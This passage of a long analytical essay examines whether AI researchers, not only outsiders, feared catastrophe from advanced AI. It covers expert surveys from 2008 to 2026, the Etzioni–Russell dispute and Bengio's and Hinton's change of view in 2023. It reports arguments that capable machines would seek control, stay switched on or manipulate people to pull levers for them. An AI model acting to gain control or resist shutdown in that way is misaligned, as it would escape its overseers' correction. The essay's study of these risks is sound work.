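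That was a real disagreement about method, and McCarthy named the field before Wiener published his warning about learning machines, so he cannot have chosen the name to exclude that warning. A critic who applied McCarthy's definition consistently could fairly say that Wiener studied a neighbouring subject, which makes him a weaker counterexample than Russell. But by 1960 Wiener was writing about a program, and Samuel, who wrote it, took him seriously enough to reply in *Science*.

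The definition also became harder to use as AI changed. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, who wrote that Wiener's vision was closely tied to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, while McCarthy emphasised logic. Jordan thought Wiener's agenda had come to dominate under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence". Sutton's slides also describe AI becoming more statistical and more dependent on data over the decades. A critic who classes Wiener as a cyberneticist or Good as a statistician because of their methods would have to class LeCun and Bengio the same way.

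Legg could be left off a list of worried AI researchers on two grounds. Before 2010 he was a theorist who mostly proved theorems about machines that nobody could build, and after 2010 he ran a company. But three of the four people Sofge interviewed also worked for companies, two of them as founders of Vicarious. If running an AI company is a reason to discount Legg's worry, it is also a reason to discount the Vicarious founders' lack of worry.

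Sutton's slides suggest another way to narrow the field. He called research on artificial general intelligence "a sort of outsider AI", because its researchers published outside the usual channels and reviewers did not check their ideas as rigorously. That describes the conference where Omohundro spoke. Sutton also criticised mainstream AI, which he thought had lost sight of its larger goals. His point about checking is a sensible reason to read Omohundro's argument with care, but not to deny that Omohundro, a former computer science professor, was an AI researcher.

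### Drawing lines around a science

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this kind of dispute "boundary-work". The term, as used in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983), refers to the way scientists describe their field in public to mark off what does not belong to it. They may do this to win authority from other professions, to exclude rivals inside the field by calling them amateurs or pseudoscientists, or to protect the field from outside control. Gieryn thought this also happened between specialties within a science.

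His main example was John Tyndall, a physicist who gave popular lectures in Victorian London. Tyndall described science as practical and reliant on observable facts when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and valuable for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. He chose the description that suited the rival he was facing, though Gieryn was careful not to accuse him of bad faith, since science really is both practical and theoretical.

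AI is both as well, so someone could do what Tyndall did. They could call AI a practical craft when Hutter gives a warning and a scholarly discipline when Musk does. Each remark might be reasonable by itself, but a person who made both would be choosing the definition to fit the speaker.

Another of Gieryn's cases is closer to the 2015 dispute. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists claimed they could judge people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged their leader, George Combe, to "produce a single practical anatomist" who would stake his reputation on the theory. Combe answered that the experts could not judge it fairly because most had already expressed contempt for it. He compared himself to Galileo and told his audiences to check the facts for themselves.

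Hamilton's challenge was fair if he would have accepted an anatomist who met it. People worried about superintelligence faced much the same challenge, and Russell, Legg and others met it. Critics who then asked for a different sort of expert would have been using the challenge to end the discussion. But the phrenologists were wrong about skulls, and Hamilton's own experiments had also contradicted one of their claims. People who restrict who counts as an expert in a science for selfish reasons may still exclude people who don't belong in it.

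There is little evidence that any one critic in 2015 kept changing the definition. Alexander described a retreat from "only crackpots believe this" to "no real experts believe this", but he gave no examples of the first claim, and different people may have made the two claims. Someone who answers one objection after another will feel that his opponents keep changing their standard, even if each of them has made only one objection.

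Harald K, one of Alexander's readers, compared AI researchers with astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, whose belief proves little because people who are optimistic about finding such life are more likely to enter the field. Alexander replied that he could accept people distrusting worried researchers as biased, as long as they did not also distrust worried outsiders as ignorant. Otherwise, he said, they had "ruled out ever trusting anyone".

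Another reader, Steve Johnson, answered that both groups might be untrustworthy for different reasons. He was right, but someone who takes this position can no longer cite calm researchers either. If working in AI makes people's opinions about its future unreliable, it does so whether they are worried or not.

### What builders know

Critics could fairly ask whether building today's systems teaches anyone much about the machines that might follow. Even for the near future, the builders' predictions have a mixed record. Sutton listed four areas (chess, Go, language and recognising objects in pictures) where the researchers building the systems had thought human ideas were the key, but large amounts of computation or data turned out to matter more. Sutton himself projected in his slides, from the trend in playing strength, that a computer would be world champion at Go in 2025, but DeepMind's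 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

Despite his experience, Selman made a similar mistake. He told Popular Science in 2015 that it was much less clear whether computers would become great programmers or great mathematicians, and that there might be fundamental barriers. He was properly cautious, but AI systems now do both kinds of work at a very high level.

Outsiders have no better claim to foresight, because ignorance of a field can make people calm about it as easily as afraid. McCarthy complained that physicists who had to think about AI usually reinvented the subject for themselves, and that some then expected it to be easy and others impossible. He was thinking of James Lighthill, whose critical report led to cuts in British funding for AI. Lighthill did not build AI systems either, and he was too pessimistic about what they could do.

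If building AI systems teaches people little about future machines, Sofge had less reason to write of the four people he interviewed that "if anyone knows whether it's time to panic", they did. Alexander's list would still show that some builders were worried, but it would give readers less reason to think the worry was justified. Davison's forecast would also have less support, since he based it partly on the progress he had seen in his own field.

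Selman seems to have partly accepted the point, since he compared the few people he wanted working on superintelligence to theoretical physicists who calculate the effects of some cosmic disaster. Those physicists don't need experience building what they study. If the comparison is right, Legg's and Hutter's years of theory were a qualification for working on superintelligence.

McCarthy's treatment of outsiders suggests a better test of who should count as a researcher than a person's job. The book he was reviewing included a long philosophical attack on AI with 124 notes, none of which cited the field's technical literature of the previous 30 years. McCarthy objected to the resulting mistakes, but he invited philosophers to read current papers and name the easiest task they thought computers could not do.

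Omohundro's argument can be tested in the same way. He said it applied whatever the system was made of, so having built lip-reading robots gave him little authority. Critics who had built something better would still have to show which step fails, for instance by describing a capable machine that has a useful goal but no reason to protect itself.

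## How many researchers agreed, and how soon they expected the danger

Before journalists took up the subject in 2015, several people had tried to find out whether only a few researchers were worried. Answering that question requires a count, but the count doesn't determine whether an argument like Omohundro's is sound.

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, president of the field's professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, David McAllester, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich, who later became president of the association. The panel held discussions by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the risks of genetic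 engineering in 1975.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. They attributed such concerns to lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors, and the panel suggested telling the public about "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The claim that these concerns came from outsiders was thus made five years before Hawking and Musk warned about AI. Yet the panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, an idea that came from Good, who was not a lay person, futurist or science-fiction author.

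The panel's report is of limited use as a count because the chairs did not sample opinion at random and gave no figures for how many members agreed. McAllester, who gave one of the warnings on Alexander's list, was a member, so there may have been some disagreement despite the word "overall". The panel also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. They felt no urgency partly because the field was moving slowly. According to Horvitz and Selman, AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing, whereas the biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden advance.

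In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote for LessWrong, began emailing AI researchers a set of questions, including how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Shane Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Michael Littman, who worked on reinforcement learning, answered "epsilon", a mathematician's word for a quantity very close to zero. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's most respected veterans, put the chance at 0.01 percent for this century, one five-thousandth of Legg's higher figure.

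Littman and Nilsson were calm for different reasons. Littman gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2050, and doubted that it could make itself far more intelligent by introspection, because it would need to try things out in the world. Nilsson gave human-level AI an even chance by 2050, and thought it 90 percent likely to become superintelligent within five years of its arrival. He accepted both steps that most sceptics denied, but still expected people to survive.

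These interviews can't show what proportion of researchers were worried, because Kruel chose whom to write to and some people ignored him. Minsky, the first person he contacted, never replied. Littman had asked his colleagues at Princeton similar questions in 2001, and thought the answers revealed more about the researchers' state of mind than about the future. That is a good reason to distrust researchers' forecasts, but the interviews are still relevant to the outsider claim, which is about researchers' state of mind.

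The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports in its abstract that the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, they approached about 550 people. Philosophers of AI and people in other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, while technical researchers put it at around 7 percent.

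One group consisted of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This shows that they were worried, but not necessarily about extinction, since "on balance bad" could mean mass unemployment.

A journalist could have found some of this before Sofge's article on Gates appeared in January 2015. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had summarised the most cited researchers' answers the month before. These researchers strongly expected human-level AI this century, but thought it very hard to say when.

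### "More than 25 years"

Etzioni thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people, so he ran his own poll. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous form in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for significant and sustained contributions to AI, and 80 (41 percent) replied. The form quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

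| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the last two rows together and reported that 92 percent of the fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one fellow who wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

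Stuart Russell was one of the 54 fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that Russell did not think superintelligence was a threat. It would imply the same about Bostrom, who had written that the experts in his own survey put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

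They were right about the poll. Only the answer "never" is much evidence of what a fellow thought about the danger, since someone who thinks superintelligence will never exist presumably isn't afraid of it. Twenty of the 80 fellows gave that answer. The other 60 could have held any opinion about what would happen once superintelligence arrived.

Each fellow also had to choose a single answer, which hid a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose every fellow had thought there was a 30 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 70 percent chance it would take longer. All 80 would have ticked "more than 25 years" or something later, and Etzioni could have reported that no expert expected it sooner. Müller and Bostrom avoided this problem by asking respondents to give dates for different probabilities. As a note by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford, points out,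 Dafoe and Russell compared the two surveys in more detail and found the results similar. The two sides therefore disagreed about how to interpret much the same data.

Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions overlook the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that nobody makes this complaint to engineers who study meltdowns in nuclear power stations. Even though cheap electricity is a good reason to build a power station, engineers still need to work on its safety.

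The magazine printed Etzioni's response on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that all three of them agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and that his article had offered "unique data on this topic". He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements, but did not reply to the objection that his data were about something else.

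Etzioni did not rule out dangerous AI. He told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about it "in the 50-year-plus, 100-year-plus time frame". Russell also expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, so their views were much closer than Etzioni's headline suggested. They disagreed mainly about whether people should start preparing now.

Russell had warned that a very capable machine with a badly chosen objective could be disastrous, and that it might take a long time to learn how to avoid this. A forecast that superintelligence is more than 25 years away contradicts neither point. To rebut him, a critic would also have to argue that the work will take less time than is left, or that nobody can usefully begin yet. If superintelligence is 40 years away, people can wait 25 years to start if making it safe takes 15, but they need to start today if it takes 40. In his poll, Etzioni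 asked when superintelligence would arrive, but not how long it would take to make it safe.

Some critics did argue for waiting. Ng thought it was too early for anyone to do useful work, and even Legg had doubts about abstract work on safety. This argument is serious, but it is no reason to think advanced AI will be harmless when it arrives.

### Asking about the danger itself

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues asked a much larger group when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. They wrote to 1,634 researchers at major AI conferences, and 352 replied (22 percent). Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that he thought the sample was a fairly good cross-section of mainstream opinion because Grace and her colleagues, unlike Müller and Bostrom, had not drawn heavily on futurist conferences.

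Grace and other colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, they invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results and was published in a journal in October 2025. A separate team, Zhang and colleagues, asked conference authors similar questions in 2019.

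| Year of survey | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI by | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

In the last column, the 5 percent for 2016 is the median respondent's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, for which the example was human extinction. At least half of the respondents therefore put the chance at 5 percent or higher. The figure is easy to misread, and Alexander did so in Astral Codex Ten when he wrote that 5 percent of the experts in 2016 had predicted an extreme catastrophe. That would mean the other 95 percent might have seen no danger at all.

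In 2023, 68 percent of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5 percent chance. A reporter who asked an optimist who saw that risk "Are you worried?" might have heard yes or no.

The surveys also summarised Russell's argument as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" and asked respondents about the problem it described. In 2023, 54 percent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents had rated it less important and less difficult in 2016. But even in 2023, they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems.

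Their opinion of Good's argument was similar. The survey asked whether AI systems that do nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought this argument had about an even chance of being broadly right, but gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level. The median chance of this happening within 30 years was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in the later surveys. Most researchers did not expect superintelligence to arrive without warning, as Sofge said, but they did not rule it out.

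### Dietterich's objection

Grace's team invited Thomas Dietterich to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions told respondents to assume that a machine better than people at every task would eventually exist, which not all researchers believe. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

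Assuming that human-level AI will exist raises the estimates of extinction risk. A researcher who thinks human-level AI has a 50 percent chance of ever existing, and a 10 percent chance of causing extinction if it does, puts the overall risk at 5 percent, so quoting the 10 percent without the condition doubles that researcher's estimate.

But Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction without telling people to assume anything. One random group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. In the first group, 47 percent answered 10 percent or more, as did 51 percent of the second. Only 38 percent went that high on the question that included the assumption, so the assumption is unlikely to explain the result.

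Those two figures support another of Dietterich's complaints, that most respondents did not analyze the risk carefully. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Chance could explain a gap of four percentage points between two groups, but people who had worked out their answers should have given a clearly lower figure for the narrower question, unless they thought loss of control was almost the only danger. The figures are better evidence of how researchers feel about the risk than of how large it is.

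Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He said that the questions left out how AI would cause extinction, and that such speculation draws attention away from urgent present problems. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has campaigned about existential risk. Grace answered that it is important to know whether most researchers see such a risk, and that at least one survey should include the question.

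Refusals like Dietterich's are a more serious problem, because if people who found the questions silly didn't respond, the survey exaggerates how common worry is. Grace's team found that most groups replied at similar rates, but they could compare only things like people's backgrounds, not the opinions of those who didn't reply. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who also ignored her invitation, suspected that junior people were more likely to answer. She may be right, but respondents' estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome varied little with seniority.

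About 2,700 people answered the general question in 2023, and 38 percent of them, just over 1,000, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. If all of the roughly 17,000 other people invited would have given a lower figure, the worried researchers are about 5 percent of the field. If the people who didn't reply resembled those who did, the share is more than a third. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and even 5 percent would disprove the claim that no researchers were worried.

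A team at University College London got a very different result when it asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that about 3 percent of the answers named existential risk and another 4 percent named the control or alignment of AI. Malicious use, other misuse and misinformation were all more common answers.

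This doesn't contradict Grace's results, though Karanam calls it a corrective to the idea that researchers fear extinction. A person who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction in the long run may be more worried about the fake videos already spreading online. People answering an open question tend to name what is already on their minds, whereas Grace's respondents were asked about extinction specifically. The *few* reading is right if "worried" means that extinction is a researcher's main concern. If it means seeing a real chance of catastrophe, the reading was probably wrong even in 2015, since surveys before and after that year found such opinions to be common.

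### Whether people who know more worry less

Many researchers believe that alarm about AI comes from ignorance. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 11 percent of respondents said that worry about AI's future comes "almost entirely" from misunderstanding the research, and another 44 percent said "to a large extent". In the same survey, 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Some respondents must have held both opinions, perhaps because the question about misunderstanding made them think of films and of people who expect a chatbot to become evil.

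In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested whether people who know less about AI risk worry less about it. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 replies. He asked how well they knew technical terms such as "instrumental convergence", the name for Omohundro's point that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The people who knew such terms least were also the least concerned.

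The evidence is thin for Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation between knowing the term and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Around ten of the respondents were safety researchers, who know these terms from their jobs and took those jobs partly because they were worried. Worry also leads people to read about safety, so their knowledge may be a result of their concern.

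Field also found that the most concerned people knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance. He then gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, including one from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine". Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the four produced a clearly measurable change in opinion. If researchers were unconcerned only because they had never encountered the arguments, reading one should have had more effect, though a five-minute passage is a weak test.

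The *ignorance* reading compares experts with outsiders, whom Field did not ask. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, puts the same questions to a regular panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of prediction. The experts include AI scientists but also economists and policy researchers. In May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause, before the end of 2050, an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median answers in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) were 62 percent for the experts, 70 percent for the superforecasters and 35 percent for the public.

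The public did not give the highest figure, which suggests that knowledge did not make people less worried. But 57.5 percent of the experts on the panel expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts seem to have expected both more good and more harm from AI than the public did.

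An accident that kills 50 people is also far from extinction. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts, 2 percent among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The groups were small, but again the people who knew most about AI were not the least worried. This evidence counts against the idea that people worry only because they don't know how the systems work. It doesn't show that the experts' worry was justified, since they may overestimate the importance of their own subject.

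### How far off the danger looks now

The dates in these surveys depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, and the combined answer was 17 years. They asked the other half how likely human-level AI was within a fixed number of years, and those answers implied a 50 percent chance in 34 years. The estimated date was 2047 for machines that could do every task but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation, although the two achievements should be nearly the same. These dates are too imprecise to support an argument that relies on the danger being far away.

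The estimated date for human-level AI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then another 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. In Field's 2025 survey, 42 percent of respondents still agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", while 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures add up to 119 percent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

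In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050, provided that it arrives this century, and saw a one in four chance of it by 2039. The median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The forecasters explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, so a more distant danger may also be a smaller one, as long as people use the time.

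Other researchers no longer think there is much time. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow the most advanced work (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). They asked for more than the 2015 open letter did, though a list of signatures can't show how many of their colleagues refused to sign. In September, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*).

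In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible, and another 33.3 percent somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, and these were not the eminent fellows Etzioni had polled ten years earlier. But only 12.7 percent said superintelligence might take more than 25 years, the answer two-thirds of Etzioni's fellows had chosen.

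## What changed when Bengio and Hinton gave the warning in 2023

In 2023, researchers began to forecast human-level AI much sooner than they had before. That spring Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, began to warn that AI might cause human extinction. All three had signed the 2015 open letter, and Sofge had presented Bengio as one of the researchers who knew better than Bill Gates. The cases of Bengio and Hinton help test explanations for why earlier warnings had so little effect, because both men had come across such warnings years before and carried on with their work.

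### What they had said before

Hinton gave the keynote at a conference on machine intelligence at the Royal Society in London in 2015. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, describes a conversation between the two men afterwards. Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control such a machine, and Hinton replied that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence".

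That is a large part of the warning Hinton gave in 2023, and he had already said it under his own name in a famous magazine. But it comes at the end of a very long article. Near the beginning, Khatchadourian wrote that the people who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence", and a reader who stopped there would not have guessed that Hinton had doubts.

Bengio was much calmer. He told Knight in January 2016 that he used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity", and that people underestimated how much science remained to be done. In a LessWrong post about the interview, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, V_V (2016) counted him among the public sceptics. David Krueger, a doctoral student in Bengio's lab, commented that he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and that Bengio had "moved".

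In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled in 2023 that he had reviewed a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. It made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman machines, and he followed Russell's argument about machines that behave in ways people don't intend. But he still thought AI research was on a good course. He believed human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his lab were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.

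Shane Legg told TIME that Bengio and Hinton had both thought him "pretty crazy" for predicting a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

Bengio and Hinton had heard the warning from practitioners and thought it concerned a distant future. The mistakes newspapers made in 2015 therefore can't explain why the two were not more alarmed. A member of the public might not have known that any AI researcher was worried, but Bengio had read Russell's book before it came out. DeepMind's discretion can't explain it either, since both men knew what Legg expected.

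### Five to twenty years

When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4, the more capable model that followed, was visibly better at reasoning, which he had expected to require new ideas. He thought its makers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. If scale had brought machines this far, one more good idea might supply what they still lacked, and he had spent over two years on a method of his own that might do so.

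In 2023, Bengio expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. In answers to common objections that he published the same year, he gave the same range for superhuman AI with 95 percent confidence, and said his earlier range had been 20 to 100 years. He probably did not calculate either percentage.

Hinton also estimated 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He told The New York Times that he had previously thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", in a passage reproduced in *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*.

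Hinton's reason was partly different from Bengio's. For years he had considered artificial neural networks inferior to the brain, but he now thought they had an advantage brains could never match. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio interview from November 2023, he explained that engineers can run 10,000 copies of the same network, each studying different data. When one copy learns something, it can send the others the changes to make to their connection strengths, so that they learn it too. People can't do this because every brain is wired differently, so they have to use words.

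Bengio, who credited Hinton with explaining this point, estimated that human speech carries 39 bits a second. Two computers with a fast connection can exchange a trillion 16-bit numbers, enough to describe a very large network, in minutes. A person would need about 13,000 years to say the same amount. This is a good reason to expect machines to learn from far more data than any person could, though it doesn't show that they will learn as much from each example as a person does. Because Bengio had partly relied on Hinton, their matching forecasts are not independent findings.

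Hinton explained the danger with an argument that Steve Omohundro and Russell had made before him. An effective machine has to set itself sub-goals, just as a traveller to the United States first has to get to an airport, and he expected gaining control to be one of them. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that machines that had read all of Machiavelli could get people to pull levers for them.

In the radio interview, Hinton called himself "a latecomer" and said that other people had talked about the risks much more than he had, but he didn't mention Omohundro or Russell. Bengio credited Russell's book. He also credited Allan Dafoe, who had joined Russell in answering Etzioni in 2016, with the point that caution keeps a scientist from claiming that a disaster is coming but leads a decision-maker to prepare for it anyway. Bengio ended his essay by urging the field to discuss "what if we succeed?",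 which is nearly the title of the section Russell had put in his textbook in 1994.

### Why the date mattered so much

Bengio's answers to objections include a formula that helps explain how a new date could change so much. He asked experts to estimate four probabilities:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
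- *C*: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: existing defences will protect people even if *B* or *C* happens.

The risk is then roughly *A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*). Suppose someone puts *B* at 50 percent, *C* at 40 percent and *D* at 80 percent. The chance that *B* or *C* happens is 70 percent, defences fail in a fifth of those cases, and the risk is 14 percent of *A*. If they put *A* at 2 percent, the risk is about 0.3 percent. If they raise *A* to 50 percent after seeing a new chatbot, the risk becomes 7 percent, although *B*, *C* and *D* have not changed.

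Hinton's change of mind was largely of this kind, since he already doubted in 2015 that people could control a more intelligent machine. But the formula covers only ten years, so it gives a very low figure for someone who thinks superhuman AI is 50 years away, even if that person expects a disaster later.

Bengio also gave up an argument for waiting that Andrew Ng had used in 2015. He answered the objection that nobody can prevent the risks of a machine whose design is unknown, just as nobody could have written air safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. "I used to think exactly like this", he replied. He thought that ChatGPT, with over 100 million users, was well past the Wright brothers' stage, and that governments should begin early because they adapt slowly.

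Bengio suspected that he'd also had a personal reason for staying calm. He wrote that people like to think their work does good, so they brush aside the thought that it might be destructive or find comfort in reassuring arguments. This fits the suspicion that some researchers dismissed the danger because they had something to lose. But Bengio wrote this after changing his mind, when he needed to explain why he had been wrong, and he warned that his new opinions might be biased too.

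### One sentence about extinction

Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023. Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, wrote that he had "officially joined a growing chorus of critics". Hinton said he wanted to discuss the dangers without worrying about how this affected Google, which fit the story that he had given up his job to speak out. But a year later he told Galanos (2024) that he had left because he was old and had used the opportunity to give a warning. He focused on the existential threat because people already recognised the other threats, while many dismissed this one as science fiction.

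On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton is listed first and Bengio second, followed by Demis Hassabis, OpenAI's head Sam Altman and Anthropic's head Dario Amodei. Legg is 12th and Russell, who was first in 2015, is 29th. Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Horvitz also signed.

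The organisers seem to have had the outsider claim in mind. They labelled each signer as either an AI scientist or another notable figure, and put Gates and Altman in the second group. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn", lists the textbooks the signers had written and the systems they had built, and does not mention Musk. It acknowledges that no leaders from Meta, where LeCun worked, had signed.

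A signature in 2023 also revealed more about a researcher's views than one in 2015. Selman could sign the 2015 letter to calm the public, but the 2023 statement compared AI to nuclear war, so nobody could sign it for that reason. Still, the statement gave no probability or date, so researchers could sign it whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

Some journalists now led with the practitioners. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, began with computer scientists who had helped build the foundations of AI. The headline of DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) attributed the warning to people who ran AI companies. Journalists could still misreport what practitioners said. Bengio complained that a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said.

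### Several changes at once

| | January 2015 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What people signed | A call for research that mentioned "potential pitfalls" | A warning about extinction |
| Founders of deep learning | Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed, but none led the warning | Hinton and Bengio led it, and LeCun rejected it |
| AI the public used | Speech recognition on phones, for example | Chatbots that could hold a conversation |
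| When Hinton and Bengio expected human-level AI | Mostly decades away or more | 5 to 20 years |
| Names in the headlines and opening lines | Often Hawking and Musk | More often AI scientists and executives |

These changes happened together, so nobody can say how much each one mattered, though the evidence separates a few of them. The arguments about control were largely familiar to Bengio and Hinton. The new factors for them were the ability of AI systems and how soon they expected advanced AI as a result. Because the first changed the second, the effects of these two factors can't be separated.

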